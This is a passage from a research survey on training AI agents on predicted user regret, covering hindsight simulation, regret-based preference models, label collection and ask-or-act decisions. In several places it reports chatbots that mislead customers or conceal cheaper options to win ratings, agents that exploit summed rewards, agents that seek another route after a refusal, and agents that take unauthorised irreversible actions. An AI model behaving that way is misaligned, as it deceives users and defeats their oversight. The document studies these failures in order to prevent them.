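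Regret, disappointment and guilt didn't differ significantly between the clerk and the website. Participants did seem to feel more responsible for the choice after the clerk's advice. On a ten-point scale, their responsibility ratings averaged 8.4 with the clerk and 6.6 with the website. When they imagined the following year, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4. Only this second difference was statistically significant, and only just. Beretta and colleagues had excluded more than half of their 85 participants, mostly for inconsistent or slow answers. With 38 people left, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in regret.

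Stachowicz and Idzikowska also found no clear difference in regret when they compared advice from an AI with advice from a human expert. However, participants in both studies imagined making the final decision themselves. Someone whose agent decides for them can regret the action or having let the agent take it, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish the two. If Yue answered "yes", a developer wouldn't know whether she thought the agent should have kept the emails or she should have stayed with the test inbox. Only the first kind of regret would help to train an agent that deletes email.

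Blame could also distort the labels in the other direction. A user who holds the agent entirely responsible might report no regret, even if they are furious, because they believe they did nothing wrong. If so, some of the worst failures would produce no regret labels. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could check by asking some users whether they regret what happened and others whether a different action would have been better.

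Beretta and colleagues worry that people who feel less responsible when following a computer's advice may take more risks. They measured feelings, not behaviour, so this is a guess. If it is right, people who feel less responsible for an agent's actions may also approve them with less care, and confirmation steps may protect users less than the students in the email experiment hoped.

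## Training experiments with hindsight and regret signals

Thumbs ratings like those that misled OpenAI typically come from people who haven't yet seen the consequences of a chatbot's advice. Liang and colleagues tested whether judgements made after the consequences would train a better chatbot. In an early version of the work, they described the remedy as simply delaying the feedback. But making real people live through bad advice to collect training data is slow and hard to justify, so the researchers simulated the consequences.

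### Judging advice after its outcome

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation trains on hindsight value instead of foresight value. It averages the user's utility over the outcomes that a separate world model predicts, rather than those the user expects.

For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to them, and buying one without it is worth −1. The chatbot doesn't know the resolution of the cheapest set but says it has 8K, which makes the customer 95% sure that it does. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives the set a 50% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0. The chatbot's claim can change the hindsight value only by changing what the customer buys, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase no longer increases the chatbot's reward.

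An inaccurate simulator can therefore still remove the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But the chatbot will still learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose travellers cancel 25% of their trips, but the simulator has them cancel only 15%. The refundable ticket is actually cheaper on average ($285 against $300), but it averages $323 in the simulation, so training would teach even an honest agent to buy the wrong ticket.

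When an agent acts for its user, the simulator also needs information about what the agent did, because the agent changes the world directly, while a chatbot affects it through what its user decides. For a booking, the developer would have to give the simulator the booking record without the agent's own account.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the simulation can stop after a limited number of steps. Suppose the best and worst possible rewards in a single step differ by R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. Stopping after N steps then changes the estimated difference between two ways of behaving by at most

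γ^(N+1) R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit falls from 9 when N = 0 to about 0.4 when N = 30. The result is less reassuring for harm that appears late, because the discount makes the error small by giving late regret very little weight. Some women, for example, came to regret sterilisation only years afterwards.

### Tests with simulated customers

The main experiments took place in an imaginary shop. The training loop has five steps:

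1. A program chooses a type of product and generates three options. Each has a price and eight features, and the description of each feature is positive, negative or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this, but the customer has to ask.
2. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer with an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. It questions the chatbot and then buys one of the options or nothing.
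3. The simulator reveals what happened. With *partial hindsight*, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the item they bought meets the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they get all of it.
4. The customer visits two such shops and chooses the one with the more satisfactory service. In ordinary training, they choose without seeing step 3.
5. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these choices.

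Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using PPO and DPO. PPO relies on a reward model, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the choices.

The researchers checked the results by scoring each purchase on its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, the first scores 1 and the second 0.77.

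The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Method | Customers judged | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

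PPO on ordinary judgements produced a chatbot with almost perfect ratings, but at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that didn't meet their one requirement, since no purchase can score below −1. Hindsight training turned the utility from negative to positive but lowered ratings somewhat. Training with the weaker simulator, which was the same small model as the chatbot, kept most of the benefit. This supports the argument about imperfect simulators, but only for an easy case, because the simulator mainly had to report whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting how a professor will react to an email.

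Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses. Ordinary training raised immediate satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility substantially. These settings add limited new evidence because both reuse the earlier format of three options with eight features and a price.

The training also transferred somewhat to unrelated tests. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary training.

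Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and described it as the only match. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Such a customer would not learn about the $770 machine through partial hindsight. Partial hindsight removes the reward for a lie that the outcome will expose, but it can leave the reward for hiding an alternative. Oracle hindsight would expose both, if someone can supply it.

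### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to a chatbot trained on ordinary judgements and the other half to one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

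| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although the hindsight-trained one served people far better. People who gave that chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate approval. Training on immediate approval may have made it a less reliable sign of a good purchase.

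"Regret" here means returning the item, so the rates cover only buyers. The groups may have contained different numbers of buyers, which could distort the comparison, but the published averages rule out a serious distortion. Every non-buyer has a utility of 0, and all utilities lie between −1 and 1. Given these limits and the spread of the scores, at least three quarters of the ordinary group must have bought something. With a return rate of 64%, at least about half of the whole group returned an item, compared with at most 23% of the hindsight group. The rate doesn't measure regret about not buying. Non-buyers received no new information, so someone whom the chatbot talked out of a suitable television would never have learned that it was suitable.

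The study provides limited evidence about predicted regret. The participants didn't choose their requirements or spend their own money, so they were mostly judging whether the chatbot had told them the truth about an assigned feature. They finished in about five minutes. They could also return the item for free, whereas irreversible actions can't be undone. Because the participants shared ten scenarios with prewritten answers, one bad answer could mislead everyone who received it, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty of the results. Still, the hindsight version did consistently better across the scenarios.

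The researchers also did not train a regret predictor. In the PPO experiments, a reward model learned which of two shops' service the simulated customer would prefer. When the customer chose in hindsight, this came close to predicting regret, but the model did not learn how likely a particular person was to regret a particular purchase. The researchers trained both chatbots in the human study with DPO, which uses no reward model.

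The training judgements all came from a language model as well. To check the model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%, and a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed.

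Other simulations have been less faithful. *TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with five AI researchers. When a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students with a false belief dropped the belief after feedback, whether or not the feedback addressed it. A simulated customer that gives up false beliefs this easily would be a poor stand-in for a person who has been misled and remains so.

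### Regret as a distance from the best behaviour

A separate line of research uses "regret" for something nobody has to feel. When people compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour, developers usually assume that they prefer the one that collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each stretch fell short of the best behaviour. The segment regret of a stretch A is

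regret(A) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

with one term for each action a taken in a situation s. V*(s) is the total reward that the best behaviour would bring on average from s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes a and behaves perfectly afterwards. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(regret(A) − regret(B))).

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for each step until it reaches its destination. One stretch takes it two steps closer, and another takes it two steps further away. The van loses two points on each, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The second stretch has a segment regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

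Knox and colleagues prove that if people gave unlimited judgements based on segment regret, covering every possible pair of stretches, any reward function that fitted them all would recommend the same behaviour as the true one. The usual model, in which people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, lacks this guarantee. For example, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. People who judge by total reward will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so nobody can tell from their answers whether the agent should gamble. People who judge by segment regret will prefer both results of the gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, and will do the opposite when it is 9.

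The usual model can also fail when tasks vary in length. Adding two points to every step in the delivery game doesn't change any comparison between stretches of equal length, but the van now gains a point per step, so it earns the most points by never arriving.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On preferences held back for testing, the regret model had an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. On this logarithmic scale, those errors mean that the three methods gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The improvement is real, but the regret model still misses most of what drives people's choices. The regret model also learned good behaviour from fewer preferences, although both models did nearly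 perfectly with enough data.

### Zero segment regret can still hurt

That game involved no chance, so it couldn't show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or the results of those decisions. The difference is large for plane tickets. The table uses the earlier fares and a 15% chance of cancelling, and includes outcome regret for comparison.

| Ticket | What happens | Segment regret | Outcome regret |
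|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable | User flies | $0 | $0 |
| Nonrefundable | User cancels | $0 | $300 |
| Refundable | User flies | $23 | $80 |
| Refundable | User cancels | $23 | $0 |

The user in the second row is the most likely to feel regret, but their segment regret is zero because the nonrefundable ticket was the better choice in expectation. The user in the last row is probably delighted, yet has a segment regret of $23. An agent that minimised segment regret would maximise expected utility, so it would be no more careful with irreversible purchases than one that minimised average cost.

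People may be able to learn to judge decisions this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tested three ways of encouraging them. Showing participants the segment regret of each stretch moved their preferences clearly towards the regret model. Teaching them to calculate it did too, but in a different game their preferences fitted the model no better than those of untrained participants. The researchers suspect that learning both the calculation and a new game tired them out. Untrained participants were also fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

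The third method, rewording the question, is the most practical for an agent's users. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" In a game without chance, the effect was small and not statistically significant. They then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that good decisions could turn out badly, and the effect was again not significant. But asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they had designed to draw attention to results, significantly moved people towards judging decisions instead.

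The rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they could have missed a useful effect. Still, their results make it risky to assume that users asked whether an agent's choice was sensible will ignore how it turned out. A developer should test the exact wording on cases where a good decision turned out badly or a bad one turned out well, such as the second and last rows of the table.

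### Language models and the regret formula

If people do judge by segment regret, developers may already be training language models on it. In ordinary RLHF, people compare single responses, and the model learns to give the highest-scoring response at each turn as if the conversation ended there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this procedure makes sense, with no change to the code, if the scores are interpreted as segment regret with the sign reversed. Such a score already accounts for where a response leads, so choosing the best response at each turn is also best for the whole conversation. Choosing by immediate reward alone would seem short-sighted, since a clarifying question does little by itself and helps only later.

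In a short talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox presents this as a hypothesis about why RLHF works so well. It still needs a direct test, because the human evidence for the regret model comes from people watching a van on a grid. Even if the hypothesis is right, raters have to predict where a response will lead, and the simulated shoppers often predicted this wrongly. Segment regret inferred from such judgements is still a stated preference, modelled with a different formula.

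The interpretation matters in practice for agents with long tasks. Knox and colleagues found that if developers treat the learned scores as rewards and add them up over a whole task, small errors in the scores can make an agent finish too early or never finish. For instance, if searching for fares and returning to the start page earned a slightly positive total, an agent could earn more by repeating those steps forever than by booking. Choosing the best-scoring action at each step avoids this problem.

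Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, built the regret formula into a new training method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it than it was before training. RePO scores each step in this way and adds a second term, the average over all later steps of

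log (probability under the model in training / probability under the model that wrote the text).

The second term measures whether the model in training would continue as the original writer did. A promising step therefore loses credit if the text continues in a way the model would avoid. A simpler version of RePO omits the original writer's probabilities when they are unavailable.

Kim and colleagues compared RePO with several methods, including KTO, on two small Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters). KTO learns from answers individually labeled good or bad, and is based on the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains. The table gives percentages, and higher is better. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often another AI model prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed competitor's, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems.

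| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 4B | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

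RePO beats DPO throughout the table, but it doesn't clearly beat KTO, which is ahead on Arena-Hard and on all five mathematics tests that Kim and colleagues gave the larger model. The size of the gain over DPO is also uncertain, because in another table in the same paper the larger model scores 63.7% on MATH with DPO, which would cut RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8.

Kim and colleagues generated their answers with language models, and in mathematics the preferred answer was the correct one. Nobody reported regret, and no model took an action with consequences. The experiments support a particular formula for learning from comparisons, but they don't show that training on people's regret works. The strong results for KTO suggest that a developer with yes-or-no regret labels could start with an existing method.

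### Training on outcomes that arrive late

Advertisers face a version of the delay problem, because a customer may buy something weeks after clicking on an advert. If a system trains too soon, it treats these customers as people who didn't buy. *TWICE* (2026) handles this with two sets of records. The system learns about purchases from clicks after a short wait, and a separate model of the delays keeps updating as later purchases come in. *DMRL* (2026) includes a model that predicts long-term rewards from people's early responses to a change and the results of past experiments. A developer could adapt both ideas to regret labels, for example by learning whether users who reopen a booking the next morning tend to regret it a month later. But users have to report their regret, because a company can't record it directly as it can a purchase.

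Recommender systems can also plan beyond the next click. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's feedback on each item in a sequence. The system generates several possible sequences and shows the user the first item of the one with the best predicted total. This resembles hindsight simulation, but the predicted feedback comes from within the session, before the user has had time to reconsider.

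Some recent work on agents uses "hindsight" to mean knowledge of how a task ended. *RELACE* (2026) scores each of an agent's actions twice, first using only what the agent knew at the time and then adding the final result, to help work out which actions mattered. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, have a language model review finished runs and list every goal the agent happened to achieve, so that a failed run can serve as a successful example of something else. For instance, if an agent books a flight to the wrong city, the run still shows how to book a flight to that city. This is useful training data, but it doesn't take into account what the traveller thought of the trip.

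None of these experiments had an agent take an irreversible action for a person who would have to live with the result. A suitable experiment could start with real errands and limited stakes. Researchers would train three copies of one agent: one on immediate ratings, one on simulated hindsight and one on regret that earlier users had reported after a month. They would assign each new user to a copy at random and give all three copies the same rules about asking for confirmation, since those rules alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Users would spend credit they could otherwise keep, and the researchers would not refund bad purchases, because refunds would make the purchases reversible.

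A month later, the researchers would question every user, including those for whom the agent had decided to do nothing. They would also record the money lost. Assessors who didn't know which copy had acted would judge whether another available action would have served the user better.

The number of users a trial needs depends on how common the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regretted bookings from 6% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,900 bookings for each copy of the agent. To detect a fall in wiped archives from one task in 1,000 to one in 2,000 with the same chance, they would need about 47,000 tasks for each copy, and dozens of people would lose their files. Real trials are therefore feasible for nonrefundable tickets, but for deletions researchers will probably have to rely on simulated files and users.

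## Collecting regret labels and building a predictor

Getting good labels is the hardest part of training on predicted regret, because users who supply labels differ from those who don't, and a model trained on those labels will be skewed toward the first group.

### Sources of labels

| Source | What it records | When it arrives | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed survey | A judgement of a named action | Weeks or months later | Users who don't reply | Users' patience |
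| Behavioural traces | Returns, cancellations, undone edits, deleted posts | Minutes to months later | Users who can't undo the action, or don't bother | Tracking software |
| Regret voiced in text | Complaints and second thoughts | When the user comes back | Users who tell someone else, or nobody | Privacy, and checking false alarms |
| Refusal at a preview | An objection to a proposed action | Before any harm | Users who approve without reading | An interruption every time |
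| Interview | Reasons, and the option the user wanted instead | Usually weeks later | Everyone outside a small sample | Staff time and payments |

A survey sent a month after the action comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to predict. It can have users judge a specific action, as the Decision Regret Scale does for medical choices. But few people answer surveys, and regret can affect who does. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and users regret 200 of them, or 2%. If 30% of the users who regret the action answer the survey and 10% of the others do, the developer gets 60 answers that report regret and 980 that don't. The observed rate is 5.8%, nearly three times the true one. The survey can also underestimate regret. If angry users have left the service, so that only 10% of users with regrets answer compared with 30% of the rest, the observed rate is 0.7%.

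Weighting the answers by inverse response probability, as TikTok does, corrects the error.

| | Regretted | Not regretted | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Survey answers | 60 | 980 | 5.8% |
| Weighted answers | 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 | 980 ÷ 0.1 = 9,800 | 2.0% |

But the developer doesn't know the 30% and 10% figures, because nobody knows how many of the users who didn't reply have regrets. Estimating these figures from users' records fails if users with regrets reply more or less often than similar users without them. If the developer has no useful information and weights every answer equally, the estimate stays at 5.8%.

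A safer method is to pick a random 500 of the 8,960 people who didn't answer and pay them enough that nearly all do. About eight would report a regret, which implies about 140 among all 8,960. Adding the 60 from the survey gives the correct total of 200. But with only eight regrets, the estimated rate could easily be anywhere between 1% and 3%.

Developers can collect behavioural traces without asking users anything, but the traces are hard to interpret. Someone who cancels a refundable ticket may still be glad to have bought it. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of code that AI agents wrote for open-source projects, tracks each piece of code until a programmer changes or deletes it. It treats such a change as neutral, since programmers also change code to add features. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), argues that findings about how long agents' code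 lasts depend on how researchers measure it. A developer tracking regret would face similar choices, such as whether to count a one-word correction to an agent's document as undoing the agent's work.

As with sterilisation, users leave the fewest traces of regret when an action is hard to undo. If the developer counts every action that nobody undid as free of regret, the model will learn to predict the least regret for irreversible actions. Traces are therefore best used to compare actions that are equally easy to undo.

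Interruptions are a trace that appears sooner. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in to correct mistakes and to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. But they also stepped in to help the agent with awkward menus and captchas, which has nothing to do with regret. Anthropic found similar variety in 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

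The researchers trained models to predict these interventions and excluded users who rarely intervened. Excluding them makes sense for predicting interventions, but a regret predictor built the same way would learn nothing about the people who watch their agents least.

### Regret in users' own words

People also write about their regrets without being asked. *ReDDIT* (Balouchzahi, Butt and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,425 posts from three Reddit forums, two about regret and one for confessions. Annotators found regret about something the writer had done in 1,503 posts, regret about something the writer had not done in 352, and no regret in 1,570. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model classified 76% of posts correctly. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives, averaged 0.715 across the three classes.

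The model's false positives most often came from posts that expressed another unpleasant feeling, such as fear or betrayal. The human labels may contain the same mistake. In one sample post labelled as regret about an action, the writer texted a girl to ask whether she liked him, and she turned him down. He is unhappy but never says he wishes he hadn't asked, so this could just as well be disappointment. Current language models would probably beat these 2022 results, but no model can tell regret from disappointment when the writer doesn't make clear which he felt.

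Earlier research on regretted posts mostly looked for posts that people *might* come to regret. In one project summarised by Balouchzahi and colleagues, Caliskan and colleagues collected about 500,000 tweets from 100,000 users. Their best model was 95% accurate at identifying users who spread private information, but sorting tweets into three privacy levels was only 70% accurate. Neither figure measures whether anyone regretted a tweet. Deleted posts would be somewhat better evidence of regret, although people also delete posts to fix typos.

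False alarms are a problem here too, because regret is rare. Among the same 10,000 actions with 200 regrets, a detector that catches 80% of the regrets and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions would flag 160 actions that users regretted and 490 that they didn't. Only about a quarter of its 650 flags would be right. To be right half the time, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of the other actions.

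A developer who treated every flag as a regret would report a rate of 6.5%. If the detector's error rates are known, the overall rate is easy to correct:

(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02.

This doesn't show *which* flags are wrong, and a predictor has to learn from individual cases. So someone has to check the 650 flags by reading the conversations or asking the users. That is much less work than checking all 10,000 actions, but it leaves 40 regrets undetected.

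### Previews and interviews

An agent that shows the user an action before taking it can get a label before any harm is done. A refusal at this stage is a stated preference, so it doesn't reflect anything the user learns later.

Approvals are much weaker evidence than refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so we should expect a high approval rate. To see whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects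 and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, a developer who recorded these approvals as "no objection" would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A preview such as "this deletes 340 photos that have no backup" should produce a better label than a line of code.

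Refusals can also be ambiguous, because the user may object to the aim of an action or only to the method. An agent that is denied permission typically looks for another way to do the same thing, which makes matters worse if the user objected to the aim. The preview should therefore let users say which one they object to.

Interviews are the best way to learn what the user would have preferred. "It should have bought the refundable ticket" and "it should have asked me" call for different changes to the agent, but a survey that asks only whether the user regrets the action would record both as "yes". In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) offer a template that would suit these interviews, although they designed it for workshops with system designers. It records the circumstances, the action, its outcome, a feasible alternative and the outcome that alternative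 would have brought.

Interviews are expensive. Pochampally and colleagues paid each student $20 for a session of about 45 minutes. At that rate, payments alone would come to $4,000 for the 200 users with a regret and $200,000 for all 10,000 users. A developer could instead interview a few dozen people for each kind of trace to learn how often a cancellation or an undone edit indicates regret.

### Labels that arrive late or never

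Some actions look free of regret only because they are recent. Medical researchers handle this problem with *time-to-event* models, in which a patient who is still alive at the end of a study counts as *censored*, meaning that the event hasn't happened yet. *Will It Survive?* treats code that nobody had changed by the end of 2025 as censored. It followed every piece of code for at least five months.

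Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 bookings, all at least a month old and half at least two months old. Users regret ten of the 1,000 within a month, including five of the older bookings. Of the 495 older bookings that remain, users regret ten in the second month. A booking therefore has a 99% chance of going the first month without regret and, if it does, a 98% chance (485 out of 495) of going the second. Multiplying these gives 97%, so the regret rate after two months is 3%. Dividing all 20 regrets by 1,000 bookings gives only 2%, which is too low because half the bookings haven't had a full second month.

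A predictor can estimate these monthly chances separately for each kind of action. The method assumes that users will regret new bookings at the same rates as old ones, which may be wrong if the developer has changed the agent in the meantime. It also counts only the first regret, so it doesn't show whether the user later got over it. Until real labels arrive, simulated hindsight can provide temporary ones.

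Other labels never arrive because the agent declined to act. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated environment, ToolSandbox. They stopped agents at 1,036 decision points, copied the state of the environment, and tried each kind of step allowed there: asking the user, searching, acting reversibly or acting irreversibly. This produced 3,115 outcomes, many for steps the agent would not have taken. A controller trained on these outcomes improved the overall scores of all three agents it was tested with. The largest gain was 0.0575, for the smallest agent.

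Unauthorised irreversible actions followed 3.4% to 4.8% of the forced steps, whichever kind the agent had to take. Making the agent ask one question therefore seems to have done little to prevent them, perhaps because the agent then carried on as before. The comparison is rough, since an irreversible step was possible at only about a fifth of the decision points. A simulator can show whether an agent completed its task without breaking a rule, but not whether a real user would have minded.

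With real users, the developer can leave some close calls to chance, as the people who tossed Levitt's coin did. For example, the agent could take a random 5% of the reversible, low-stakes actions that it would normally decline. Each label from these cases then counts as 20, like a survey answer from a group that replies 5% of the time. Doing this with irreversible actions would mean causing real losses to collect data, so for those the agent could instead tell the user later what it declined to do and ask whether they wish it had gone ahead.

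### What the predictor should estimate

An agent's predictor, unlike the medical and phone-use models, needs inputs that describe the decision: the user's request, the proposed action, the realistic alternatives, how easily each can be undone, and relevant facts such as whether a backup exists. The request is especially useful because it records what the user intended, which Ahmed and colleagues couldn't observe before a session started.

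The predictor should estimate severity as well as probability. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of costing the user $5 and another has a 0.1% chance of costing $5,000. A model trained on yes-or-no labels will rate the first as 100 times worse, even though its expected loss is 50 cents, compared with $5 for the second. To measure severity, developers could ask users how much they would pay to undo the action.

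Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. It used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is sensible because users can regret things they asked for. But averaging the harm grades would be misleading, since a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 5.

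The probabilities also need to be *calibrated*, which means that when the predictor gives many actions a 1% chance of regret, users regret about 1% of them. Developers often add extra regretted cases to the training sample so that the model sees enough of them, but this makes its estimates too high. If users regret half the cases in the training sample but only 2% of cases in actual use, an estimate of 90% should be corrected to about 16%.

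Calibration is hard to check for rare harms. To be 95% confident that users regret fewer than 1 in 1,000 deletions of a certain kind, a developer needs about 3,000 labelled deletions of that kind with no regrets. It is more practical to group similar actions, such as all deletions without a backup, and compare the number of regrets in the group with the number predicted.

### A reward in training or a check before acting

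A developer can use the finished predictor as a reward in training or as a check on each proposed action before the agent takes it. A reward improves the agent's proposals and adds no computation after training. But training tries a huge number of actions and reinforces those the predictor scores well, including ones whose regret it underestimates. A check doesn't reinforce such actions as long as nobody trains the agent to pass it. The developer can also adjust a check without retraining the agent, but a check can only stop bad proposals, not improve them.

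The two uses require different kinds of accuracy from the predictor. Liu and colleagues use their controller's predictions only to rank the available steps, so they don't assume that its probabilities are calibrated. A check that weighs expected regret against the burden of asking a question needs the predicted amounts to be accurate. Developers who combine the two uses should train separate predictors on different labels, because an agent trained to satisfy one predictor will tend to pass that predictor's check even when the predictor is wrong.

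A regret check should also use the user's request and the relevant facts from earlier steps, as well as the final page. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that operate a computer through its screen were asked to answer "submit" or "stop" just before confirming a transaction. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the page in front of the agent, but the question made almost no difference when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier in an email.

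### When to act, ask or decline

Asking pays when the expected regret it averts is greater than the cost of the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the same rule in terms of utility. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = expected utility after hearing the answer − expected utility of acting now,

and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking. The two versions agree because expected outcome regret is a constant minus expected utility.

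Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder. If the user still needs it, deleting it costs them $500. If they don't, keeping it costs them $10. Asking the user costs $1 worth of attention. If there is a 2% chance that the user needs the folder, deleting it has an expected regret of $10, so a question that removes this risk is worth the $1. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected regret is 50 cents, and the agent should delete the folder without asking.

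This assumes the user answers correctly. If they approve deletions without reading and catch only 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking costs $1 and still leaves 86.4% of the expected regret. The table shows what the agent should do in each case, depending on the chance that the user needs the folder.

| User | Delete | Ask | Keep without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
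| Always answers correctly | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Catches 13.6% of mistakes | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 2.0% | Above 2.0% |

Asking a careless user is best only in a very narrow range, so the agent should usually decide by itself whether to delete or keep.

Even attentive users omit relevant facts when they reply to an agent. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a person knew facts that the agent didn't. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. A developer who tunes the rule on simulated users will therefore overestimate how much regret a question prevents.

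Tang and colleagues also measured which facts were worth asking about. For each fact, they used minimax regret to measure how much not knowing it could worsen the result, which is zero if the same plan is best either way. In one task, the true price of maltose changed a sweet maker's best recipe, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowered the profit, so there was no reason to ask about it. The four models they tested weren't good at telling facts that mattered from facts that didn't. They uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second.

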